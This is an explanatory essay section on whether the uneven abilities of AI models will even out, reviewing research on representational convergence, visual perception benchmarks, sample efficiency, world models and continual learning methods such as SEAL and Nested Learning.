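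In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed, in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learned from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things, much as photographs and sentences are different shadows of one world. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text would both come to represent wolves as close to dogs and far from buses.

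Huh's team tested this by giving photographs to a vision model and matching captions to a language model. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in each model's space and counted how many appeared in both. Here is an invented example with five items and two neighbours each, in which the cat was photographed on a sofa.

| Item | Two nearest photographs | Two nearest captions | In common |
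|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | sofa, dog | dog, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Sofa | bed, cat | bed, dog | 1 of 2 |
| Bed | sofa, cat | sofa, dog | 1 of 2 |

The models share seven neighbours out of ten, so the score is 0.7. With random neighbours, the score would average 0.5, because each item has only four possible neighbours. The actual test used 1,024 pairs of pictures and texts, so chance agreement was much lower. The main result was that stronger language models agreed more with vision models.

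Huh's team suggested three causes. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable ways to organise what it has learned than a network with one task. A larger network is more likely to find the best of these ways. And training tends to favour simple solutions, so networks that fit the same facts will often end up with the same one.

If brains face the same pressures, they should have found the same solution. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws a testable prediction from this idea, that whatever makes models converge with one another, such as greater size and skill, should also make them more like brains. Work from 2024 by Hosseini and colleagues, cited in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), offers some support by linking convergence among networks to how well they predict brain activity. But the monkey recordings count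 against the prediction, because past about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate networks matched the brain less well. Networks may therefore be converging on something other than the way primates see.

### How much really converges

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question whether the networks converge as much as the original scores suggested, because 1,024 pairs are too few to show it. In a collection that small, a beagle's nearest neighbours are probably just other dogs, and any two models that can tell dogs from other things will agree on them. A collection of a million contains thousands of dogs, and the models must agree on which few are most like this beagle. The team found that agreement falls sharply in larger collections unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and that it has stopped rising with the strength of recent language models.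 They conclude that models share a coarse picture of the world, but they see no evidence that this extends to finer details.

Bigger networks can also score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. If researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, two networks of 10 layers offer 100 chances of a lucky match, and two networks of 50 layers offer 2,500. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by shuffling the pairs, so that the photograph of the dog might go with the caption about the bed. Any agreement that remains after shuffling must be an artefact, so they counted only agreement above that level.

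After the correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. Networks still agreed on which points were near neighbours, even between vision and language, but not on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which things are close to which.

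Others doubt that this settles what is shared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that kept their trend differ from those that lost it both in scale and in what they compare. Two maps, for example, may agree on who someone's neighbours are but not on how many metres away they live. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) goes further and replaces the single question of whether two models are alike with a family of criteria, some stricter than others. On its account, how developers train models and what they train them to do determine which criteria the models reliably meet.

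Some convergence therefore remains after every correction so far, which supports the hypothesis, but it is modest. Practically every person and every competent model represents dogs, wolves and cats as similar, and people and models can share that much and still have very different abilities.

### From similar representations to similar mistakes

To predict that jaggedness will fade, a supporter of the transient view must also show that similar representations lead to similar successes and failures, which they need not do. Suppose two models arrange six photographs identically, from the most dog-like at 1 to the most wolf-like at 6. The first three are dogs and the last three are wolves. Model A calls everything above 2.5 a wolf, so it gets the third dog wrong. Model B calls everything above 4.5 a wolf, so it gets the first wolf wrong. Their representations are the same, but they have no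 mistakes in common, and κ is −0.2, which means their errors overlap less than chance would predict.

CORnet-S once ranked as the most brain-like model of vision on Brain-Score, a benchmark that scores networks partly by how well they predict the activity of neurons in primate brains. Yet its mistakes were no more like people's than those of a standard ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues found at most a weak relation between a network's results on Brain-Score and its error consistency with people.

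Averages over many inputs can also hide important differences on individual ones. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* measures convergence one picture at a time and finds that different models represent some pictures similarly and others differently. If mistakes are concentrated on the pictures that models represent differently, two systems could agree on nearly all pictures and still fail on different ones.

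But representations and mistakes are related. When Fel's team trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people, the networks' decisions about half-hidden animals also became more like people's, though they hadn't been trained for that. A network seems more likely to behave like people if it uses the same evidence than if it represents the same things as similar. This gives some support to the view that unevenness is a passing stage, but the change came from deliberate training on human data, not from scale.

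People who hold the lasting view often make the reverse inference, from different mistakes to different minds. This is safer but still limited. Two people have the same kind of brain, yet their κ on the mixed pictures was only 0.331, so a low κ doesn't prove that two systems work differently. A high κ wouldn't prove that they work alike either, as Geirhos and colleagues illustrate with Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort lists by different procedures but always produce the same result. Some adversarial examples also mislead people, which suggests that a few of the strangest machine failures are closer to human error than they look.

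Even strong evidence that machines and people make different mistakes wouldn't show that the difference must last, since the harmonizer reduced a similar one with an extra term in the training formula. It is unclear whether developers will want to do this for commercial models. Learning from people made networks more accurate in the harmonizer experiments, so developers have an incentive as long as people have something to teach. Once a machine is better than people at a task, there is also a reason to keep the difference, because a human reviewer is useful mainly for making different mistakes from the machine. The fifteen models in the Colombian study couldn't correct one another because they made the same mistakes.

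## Whether training on images, video and physical action will close the gaps in perception

The networks that researchers compared with monkeys learned mostly from labelled photographs, whereas language models learn mostly from text. People rarely write down what anyone can see or feel. Few books explain, for example, how far a full cup can tilt before it spills. A supporter of the transient view can therefore blame many of the models' odd mistakes on missing experience, and expect the mistakes to disappear once models learn from pictures, video and physical action. Companies have trained models on pictures, so part of this prediction can already be tested.

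### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text converted into lists of numbers. To add a picture, the software cuts it into small squares called patches. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the patches around it. Another component converts these lists into the format of text tokens, and the language model then processes the picture and the user's question together.

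The encoder can be tiny compared with the rest of the model. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active at a time. The model's encoder has 400 million weights.

Visual detail can be lost before it reaches the language model. Software often shrinks a large picture before cutting it up. At a quarter of the original width, a two-pixel gap between two lines becomes half a pixel and blurs. In many systems, the encoder also processes the picture without the question, so it can't preserve more detail in the part the question is about. The language model may also fail to use details that do reach it.

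### Two lines on a white background

Helen Toner's example of models that couldn't count how often two lines crossed resembles a task in *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). The paper took the idea from opticians' eye tests and used simple shapes that overlapped or nearly touched. In the line-crossing task, each line has a single bend, and the model has to say whether the two lines cross zero, one or two times. Four leading models averaged 57% on 1,800 pictures, compared with 33% for guessing. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 75%. The models tended to do worse when the lines were closer together. The researchers assumed that people would get everything right but did not test this.

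"Blind" is too strong a word for what they found. When they put more space between the shapes or letters, some models became almost perfect, so those models had evidently understood the questions. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read one fact from the encoder's output. On two small open models, the probes determined how often the lines crossed, and whether two circles touched or overlapped, with more than 99% accuracy. The encoder had therefore preserved the necessary detail, but the language model had failed to turn it into the right answer. However, a probe's task is easier because it learns to answer only one question, and the large commercial models may have failed for other reasons.

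If a model receives visual detail but doesn't use it, sharper images won't help much, but more training with pictures might. Later scores suggest that it did. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 96.9% on the whole test for its Qwen3.5-27B model, compared with 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. These scores are averages over all the tasks, so a model could still be weaker on the crossing-lines task than on the others. But a failure that seemed basic in 2024 had largely disappeared in a fairly small model about two years later.

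### Puzzles for small children

Newer tests use pictures that are harder for models but still easy for people. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 puzzles that need very little language, such as matching an object to its shadow or following a tangled line to its end. Adults got 94.1% right, while the best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%. On the tangled lines, the model got 13% and adults got 89.5%.

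The researchers also gave a shorter version to children. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, three-year-olds scored about 40% and six-year-olds about 65%, and most of the leading models did worse than the three-year-olds. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven and also found a substantial gap. It connects the gap with Moravec's paradox, the observation that advanced reasoning can be easier for machines than the perception and movement that come naturally to a child.

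Scores on BabyVision then rose quickly, especially when models could write and run code while looking at a picture. The figures below come from the developers Qwen and Moonshot AI, the latter in *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3* (2026).

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5% | 40.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.8% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.2% |
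| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | not given | 90.5% |
| Adults | 94.1% | not applicable |

A short program can crop a picture, enlarge part of it or compare two areas pixel by pixel. Such programs raised GPT-5.4's score by another 30 points without any change to its weights. As with the ARC-AGI games, it seems fair to count this help, because people also look again, lean closer and follow a line with a finger.

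Kimi K2.5 gained only 4 points from code, while its successor gained almost 29, so a model evidently has to be good at using a tool to benefit much from it. Kimi K2.5's developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual material, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), but without code it still got barely more than a third of the puzzles right. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that models only need to take in enough pictures.

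The later gains are harder to interpret. Qwen's August 2026 model scored 65.7% on BabyVision without code, up from 28.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size. Scores rose much less on a test of questions about everyday photographs, from 84.1% to 85.9%, and on ERQA, a test of the visual understanding a robot would need, from 62.5% to 65.5%. If the model had improved at seeing in general, one would expect a larger gain on ERQA, which had plenty of room for improvement. The developers may have trained it on puzzles like those in BabyVision. That would be legitimate, and Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training examples themselves to see how much training helps, but it would make the BabyVision gain weaker evidence about perception in general.

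### Failures of seeing and failures of reasoning

When a model miscounts the eggs in a box, it may have failed to detect an egg or lost track while counting. Training on more images might fix the first problem without fixing the second, so it matters which one caused the error.

On the 2024 test, models that reasoned at length did no better than ordinary ones (about 72% and 73%), which suggests that reasoning wasn't what they lacked. *Are VLMs Really Blind* (2024) split the task into two steps, first describing the picture in words and then answering the question from that text. This improved results on simple geometry, so some of the information must already have been available, but it made no significant difference to counting.

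In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures of basic shapes, such as circles and triangles, changing one feature at a time. Models counted reliably when all the shapes were of the same kind but failed badly when kinds were mixed. They can therefore recognize triangles and count them, but they seem to lack a way to keep the triangles separate from other shapes while counting, which is partly a matter of seeing and partly of reasoning.

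The gains from code don't separate perception from reasoning either. Code can help a model see a maze by enlarging a corner of it, but it can also search the maze for a way out, which does the reasoning for the model as well.

Models sometimes misread a picture by reporting what usually appears instead of what is there. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, showed models a cartoon speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". All four models in the example, including GPT-6 Astra, answered "Grito" on all three attempts. "Grito" is Spanish for "shout" and is the word that would normally appear in such a bubble. This looks like the habit that McCoy and colleagues found in o1, which decoded likely messages better than unlikely ones. The habit comes from learning what usually appears, and pictures have usual contents too, so training on more of them could strengthen it.

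### What current models still miss

HumanSightBench, from November 2026, is the most demanding of these tests. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people independently answered it correctly from the picture alone, and they excluded questions that a model could answer without the picture. They then removed questions that models already handled well, leaving 2,876 questions. Here are the results for two successive OpenAI models on some of the 21 abilities.

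| Ability | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Judging orientation from another viewpoint | 23.1% | 56.5% |
| Reading what a text says | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| All 2,876 questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

These numbers make models look worse than they are in daily use, because of the questions that Su and colleagues removed. Suppose a model can answer 95 of 100 everyday questions, and researchers remove 90 of the ones it gets right. It will score 5 out of 10 on the rest. The scoring is generous, though, because a model gets credit if any of three attempts is right. A model that was right half the time on every question would score 87.5% if its attempts were independent. GPT-6 Astra's 27.5% on counting is therefore very low, but it doesn't measure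 how much everyday counting the model gets right.

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all 21 perceptual abilities, which brings it closer to human performance, but its abilities were less even, with 65 points between its best and worst compared with 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The line-tracing scores are less certain than the others. They come in steps of four points, which suggests that the test had only about 25 questions.

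In one question, the model has to count the rings in a picture that are exactly the same colour as a marked one. The answer is 106. GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 on its three attempts, and the other models in the example gave answers from 16 to 171. People don't see 106 rings at a glance either, but count them one at a time and keep their place, perhaps with a finger. A program could probably count these rings easily by matching the colour exactly, but it would have more trouble with a photograph of a crowd in which people partly hide one another.

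The tests suggest that training on pictures has closed most of the gap on simple overlapping shapes and narrowed it a lot on tracing lines. Code has closed most of the remaining gap on the BabyVision puzzles. Models are still weak at counting in cluttered pictures and at reading what is there instead of what one would expect. PerceptionBench, Moonshot AI's own test of basic visual perception, also shows how much a result depends on the choice of test. Claude Fable 5 scored 57.2% on it, and Moonshot AI reports no model above 60%, though it gives no human score for comparison.

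This record fits the view that uneven abilities are a passing stage better than the 2024 results suggested it would. But it doesn't show that richer input alone removes odd failures. As with the ARC-AGI tests, most of the clear improvements came on tasks that developers already knew to train for.

### Twenty hours of practice

Yann LeCun's point about 17-year-olds who learn to drive in 20 hours is about sample efficiency, which is how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. In the post that NDTV quotes, LeCun wrote that Musk's company has "billions of hours of training data" and still no car at level 5, the standard for a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training for the task. If machines need vastly more experience than people do, something important must be missing from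 the way they learn.

One reader answered that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training. That is fair, because a teenager starts the first lesson already knowing what a pedestrian is and that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it. But 17 years at 15 waking hours a day is only about 93,000 hours. LeCun spoke of billions of hours, and even one billion is more than 10,000 times as much. Much of that recorded driving must be nearly identical stretches of road, so the useful amount is smaller, though probably not 10,000 times smaller. Karpathy's newborn zebra suggests that evolution also supplied some of the teenager's skill.

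LeCun could also accept that teenagers learn to drive quickly because they have spent years finding out how the world behaves, and argue that machines should do the same before anyone teaches them to drive. This is roughly what he proposes.

Another reader objected that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and that it doesn't matter what anyone calls level 5, but gave no safety figures. Driverless services do exist, but they run in areas and conditions that their operators have chosen. The gap has closed for passengers inside those areas, but the limits still matter to the question of jaggedness. A teenager who learned to drive in one town can drive in the next, while an operator has to establish that its cars can cope there before it opens the service.

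A learner that needs a lot of data can still become excellent, and once one car has a skill, the company can copy it to every other car. Poor sample efficiency therefore doesn't put a limit on ability where data is plentiful. It does make a machine's abilities depend on how much data there happens to be for each task. If LeCun is right about the way machines learn, his argument explains why they are jagged as well as why they drive badly. (A third reader told LeCun that he sounded like people who mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The history of the crossing lines is a point in that reader's favour, since it shows how badly a single failure can predict the future.)

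### Learning how the world behaves

LeCun wants machines to learn world models, largely from video. A world model predicts what will happen next, and what would happen if the machine took a particular action. A driver who can foresee sliding on an icy bend doesn't have to slide off the road to learn to slow down. LeCun's version predicts a summary of the scene, such as where the cars will be, rather than every pixel, because nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move and it hardly ever matters.

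Programs that generate images and video take a different approach, since they have to produce every pixel, and they offer a hint of what can be learned from visual material. Chen and colleagues gave 280 of their puzzles to such generators, including OpenAI's Sora 2, and asked for the answer as a drawing. A generator would trace the path through a maze, for example, or circle the odd one out. The generators showed promise at following lines and spotting small differences, which models that answer in words had struggled with, but they weren't reliable. Some of what looks like poor vision may therefore come from having to put the answer into words, when a child would often point or draw instead.

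A model can perceive a scene well without being able to act well in it. It can score highly on ERQA, for example, by answering questions about a scene without moving any objects. Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots better than its predecessors is more direct evidence of acting well, but the two-armed robot in its benchmark was simulated, and simulated objects don't break or slip in all the ways that real ones do.

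The main obstacle to physical skill may be a shortage of data. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no similar store of recordings from robots. Video shows how a hand moves around a cup, but not how hard the fingers press or what commands a robot's motors would need to do the same.

An example with invented figures shows why sample efficiency matters so much for robots. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 20 hours a day, collecting 20,000 hours of experience daily. A skill that needed a billion hours would take about 137 years to learn. If a world model learned from video cut the requirement to a million hours, the same robots would need 50 days. The company could also buy more robots or let them practise in simulation, but how much experience a robot needs could decide between the transient view and the moderate lasting view for physical work.

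### A body with other senses

A robot's body wouldn't have to resemble ours. Many self-driving cars carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light, and a robot could have a thermal camera or no sense of touch. Such a machine's tasks might make it more like people in some respects, while its senses might make it less like them in others.

Training on physical tasks that people do would make an AI system's abilities more like ours. A robot that works in kitchens has to deal with drawers, wet glasses and people who walk in without warning, whatever sensors it uses. It would get practice at the ordinary things that text leaves out, and its weakest abilities by human standards would probably improve.

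A robot's mistakes could still become stranger as it gains new senses. A robot with only a thermal camera can spot a cat in a dark garden that a person would miss, but it can't see through a window or read a printed page if the ink and paper are equally warm. Adding an ordinary camera would let it read the page and keep its advantage in the dark. Each extra sense could help the robot catch up with people while also giving it strengths they don't have, so its abilities might not even out.

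Engineers could make robots more humanlike by restricting them to cameras placed where eyes would be, but the robots would lose useful information. Few customers would want a car that misjudges distances in fog just because people do. However, better senses will also make some of the machine's behaviour harder for people to check. If a car brakes for something that only its lidar detected, a passenger can't tell by looking through the windscreen whether the car has made a mistake.

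## Whether learning on the job would remove the unevenness

A language model normally stops learning when its developer releases it, whereas a teenager who has passed the driving test keeps improving for years. Supporters of the transient view rely heavily on this difference, and Demis Hassabis lists continual learning first among the parts that today's systems lack. If a model could learn from its work, it might correct its weaknesses, including ones that nobody had thought to test.

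### Useful at once, but no better after six months

By June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to clean up transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays (Patel 2025). He rated them five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing what he and his audience liked, but the models did not improve after the first day because he had no way to give them feedback that lasted.

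Patel compares this to a way of teaching the saxophone. A pupil tries once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never touched the instrument. No pupil learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

Models did get better at Patel's tasks, but not because of anything he taught them. In a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Patel rated them about seven out of ten at choosing clips, and he still hired people to do it. In 2025 he had estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. A co-author of the forecast *AI 2027* replied that he expected this by the end of 2028, because automated research would speed up work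 on learning too.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that people and models differ only in degree in how they learn. He argued that people at work mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also thought that in 2025 models failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as getting confused during long programming tasks. If he was right, learning on the job would remove fewer weaknesses than Patel hopes.

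### Lessons that don't carry over

A model that learned from its mistakes would still have to apply each lesson to new cases. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that current models do this well. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that adds a second bug to a program while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

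Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because she seems to learn faster. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, without quite meaning to, which would make models look better on tests than they are at work.

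Suppose, as an invented example, that a job involves 10,000 variants of some awkward situation, the model gets all of them wrong, and a colleague corrects it once every working day. If each correction fixes 100 variants, the model needs 100 working days to learn them all. If each fixes only two, it needs 5,000, or about 20 years. A model that learns continually can therefore still take too long to become reliable to be useful, if each correction fixes too few variants.

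Sutskever doesn't think this limitation is permanent. Evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so he infers that people have a better way of learning than machines do. This suggests to him that machines could learn that way too, unless neurons do much more computation than researchers think. He said he had ideas about the method but couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them.

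### Learning without changing the weights

A model can already learn a little during a task, through what is called in-context learning. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. He replaced them with his own text and told the model so, and it then began to make good suggestions. The model's weights don't change, but it now predicts what comes next from text that includes the corrections. The improvement is lost when the session ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

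Amodei thinks that larger-scale in-context learning and very broad training "may just be enough". In *Dario Amodei*, his interview with Patel, he said that a million-token context holds as much as a person might read in days or weeks. A programmer may need six months to learn a company's code, while a model can read it at the start of the task. According to Amodei, users of Anthropic's coding tool rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

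Patel objected that code is unusual, because a software project is already a written record of what a newcomer has to learn. Amodei answered that code at least shows that a model can get from its context what a person takes months to learn. Earlier in the interview, he had said that an AI video editor could learn what it needed by looking through past interviews and their edits, reading viewers' comments, and asking Patel and his staff questions. That could work in jobs that leave a lot of records. In a job like that of Helen Toner's grants manager, where most of the knowledge is in people's heads, the system would have to ask its colleagues the same questions every week unless it could keep the answers.

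Learning on the job this way would also require a very long context. If a million tokens correspond to a week of learning, six months would take about 26 million. Patel said that models get worse at using their context when it becomes very long. Amodei attributed this to developers training models on shorter contexts than they later let customers use. He called the remaining difficulty an engineering problem, mainly one of storing data about every earlier token in the chips' memory.

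The two also disagreed about what current training implies about the future. In a December 2025 essay reposted by Grilo (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel had written that training models on verifiable outcomes would be "doomed" if a human-like learner were close, because nobody would pay to teach a model to use a particular office program if it could soon learn that by itself. Amodei replied that the aim isn't to cover every skill. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, and GPT-2 generalised better because OpenAI trained it on a much broader range. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers add more kinds of task. He was least sure about work that is hard to verify, such as writing a novel.

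Companies can make in-context learning last longer by storing notes. The harness has the model write down what it learned at the end of a session, then searches those notes in the next session and puts the relevant ones into the context window. This is cheap, and people can read and correct the notes, but it is close to what the saxophone teacher does. Patel found that Anthropic's coding tool would undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary didn't include the reason for the improvement. Ethan Mollick's world-building agents, by contrast, wrote down so many rules that work nearly stopped.

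Some systems store whole answers instead of lessons. *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) describes agents with two such stores, one for recent exchanges and one for frequent or significant ones. In a test with 310 prompts, the agents found a stored match for 47.7%. Reusing stored answers saves computing, but it doesn't make an agent better at questions that have no match.

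GPT-6 Astra's large gain on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which came from better context management alone, is good evidence for Amodei's position. But those games test whether a model can keep track of one game, while Patel's editors had to keep track of his preferences for months.

### How new training overwrites old

Changing a model's weights comes closest to how people learn. But training a network on something new tends to damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have studied since the 1980s.

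Training a model on one kind of case can change its output on another, as an example with only two weights shows. Suppose a model suggests how many minutes a podcast clip should last. It starts with *a* minutes for any clip and adds *b* if the clip is funny. After training, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so funny clips get 3 minutes, which is what the host wants. Serious clips get 2, but the host decides they should get 4. His engineer trains the model on serious clips until *a* reaches 4. Serious clips are now right, but funny ones get 5 minutes, although the host still wants 3.

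The model could have learned both lessons, since *a* = 4 and *b* = −1 would give the right length for every clip. But *b* doesn't affect the answer for a serious clip, so training on serious clips never changes it. In a large network, most weights contribute to many abilities, so training on one job can disturb others that seem unrelated.

The obvious remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. If the engineer had included some funny clips, training would have found the −1. Brains may do something similar. Behrouz and colleagues describe how the brain replays recent experiences while moving them into long-term memory, partly during sleep. *CodeIt* (2024) used replay to train a language model that writes programs to solve ARC puzzles. Prioritizing the most important past attempts reduced forgetting, and the model solved 59 of 400 test puzzles.

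For a commercial model, though, the engineers would need examples of everything it can do, because they don't know in advance which ability an update will damage. If they leave something out, the model could get worse at it without anyone noticing. Continual learning could therefore create new weak spots of the kind that supporters of the transient view hope it will remove.

Another remedy is to leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original abilities, but while it is in place the model can still give worse answers to old questions, as happened in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

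### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to turn new information into its own training material, called a self-edit. The MIT team based the idea on students, who usually rewrite a textbook as notes rather than memorise it as it stands. After the model writes a self-edit, the researchers train it on that material and test it. They then use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to write the kinds of self-edits that led to the best results.

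In one experiment, a model with seven billion weights had to learn facts from short passages, then answer questions without seeing the passages again. The model wrote self-edits, which were lists of things that followed from the text. During practice, it wrote five for each of 50 passages, and the researchers trained it to write more like the best one for each passage. They did this twice.

| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
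|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. The small model understood the passages well when it had them in its context, so putting new knowledge into the weights evidently takes more than showing a model the text. Practice at writing notes helped a lot, and its notes became slightly better for this purpose than GPT-4.1's. But the small model still got more than half of the questions wrong.

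A second experiment, whose result is better known, used puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and a model of only one billion weights. The model chose from a menu of ways to turn a puzzle's few examples into more training data, such as rotating or flipping the grids, and it set how fast and how long to train. Without training on the examples, it solved none of the puzzles. When it trained using its own choices, it succeeded in 20% of attempts before it had practised making them and in 72.5% afterwards.

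The researchers used 11 puzzles for practice and 8 for the test, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings. The model made five attempts at each test puzzle, so 72.5% means 29 of 40 attempts. (An opinion piece in Mint says the model solved over 70% of the puzzles, but 72.5% of eight puzzles would be 5.8.) Settings that people had worked out earlier succeeded every time. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose good settings for its own training, but it gives very little evidence of how many new puzzles such a model could solve.

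Zweiger and colleagues also tested for forgetting. They trained the first model on one passage after another and retested it on questions about the earlier ones. Its answers gradually got worse but never collapsed. The researchers hadn't included anything to prevent forgetting, so better methods should improve on this result. But the test covered only a short series of passages, and an employee takes in far more information in a week.

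### Memories that change at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, want to change the network itself. They describe the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as having memory that updates at two extreme speeds. One part takes in each new token immediately but keeps it only while it stays in the context. The other holds what the model learned in training and never changes afterwards. Brains also update at many speeds in between, and Nested Learning tries to give networks the same range.

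In their design, a model has a series of memory blocks that update at different rates. For example, one block might update after every paragraph, the next after every chapter and another after every book. The fast block adapts quickly but soon forgets. Slower blocks keep what they learn, so the model can recover part of what the fast block loses if a slower one has picked it up. The team's test model, Hope, combines these blocks with a module that learns to adjust how it updates itself.

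The researchers tested whether Hope could sort texts into categories as new categories were added, while still recognising the old ones. They report that it was more accurate on three collections of texts than in-context learning and the other continual-learning methods they tried. They also describe promising results on learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents. However, these are the inventors' own tests. Each text in the sorting task also has one correct label, which makes the task much easier to learn from than a job.

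Patel had written that he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models. Behrouz and colleagues propose doing so by starting the memory blocks with weights from a trained model. Developers might then be able to convert a current model instead of building a new kind. The method still needs work, since a network that keeps modifying itself can become unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the idea to images, limits the size of each update so that disturbances can't grow from one step to the next.

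None of this seems to have reached customers yet. A technology lawyer writing in Mint guesses that AI companies are holding back for safety reasons. Results from tests done before release might no longer apply to a model that had been changing for months. In February 2026 Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Patel expects a flawed early version to appear well before anything that learns as people do.

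### What experience could even out

If continual learning worked, its most certain effect would be to improve models' memory and learning. That would make models far more useful, but it alone would make their abilities only slightly more even. In Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories. If it had scored 10, the standard deviation of its ten scores would have been 2.7 points instead of 3.1. Any larger reduction in unevenness would have to come from what the model went on to learn.

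What a system learns on the job will depend on the feedback it gets. SEAL needs a set of questions with known answers for every passage, which Zweiger and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest that models could write their own questions. Patel had doubts about a similar idea, in which a model would turn his general comments into practice problems with checkable answers, because his editors learned many things that nobody could turn into such problems.

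People can often tell how well they are doing before anyone assesses them. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she made a mistake, and a learner driver can feel that he took a bend badly. Sutskever connects this ability with what researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score for the result. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient.

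If models can't judge their own work, learning on the job will help most with tasks that have clear results. These are largely the tasks models already excel at, so their abilities would become less even. Mollick's experience with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests this is a real danger, since a model that doesn't notice its paper is far too long will learn nothing from having written it.

But Mollick did notice, and so would many other users. Every day people tell models that a text is dull or that a plan won't work, and the models lose nearly all of these corrections when the session ends. No program could grade such work automatically, but a model that learned from its users wouldn't need one. This is the best reason to expect that continual learning would help with taste and judgement, where other kinds of training help least.

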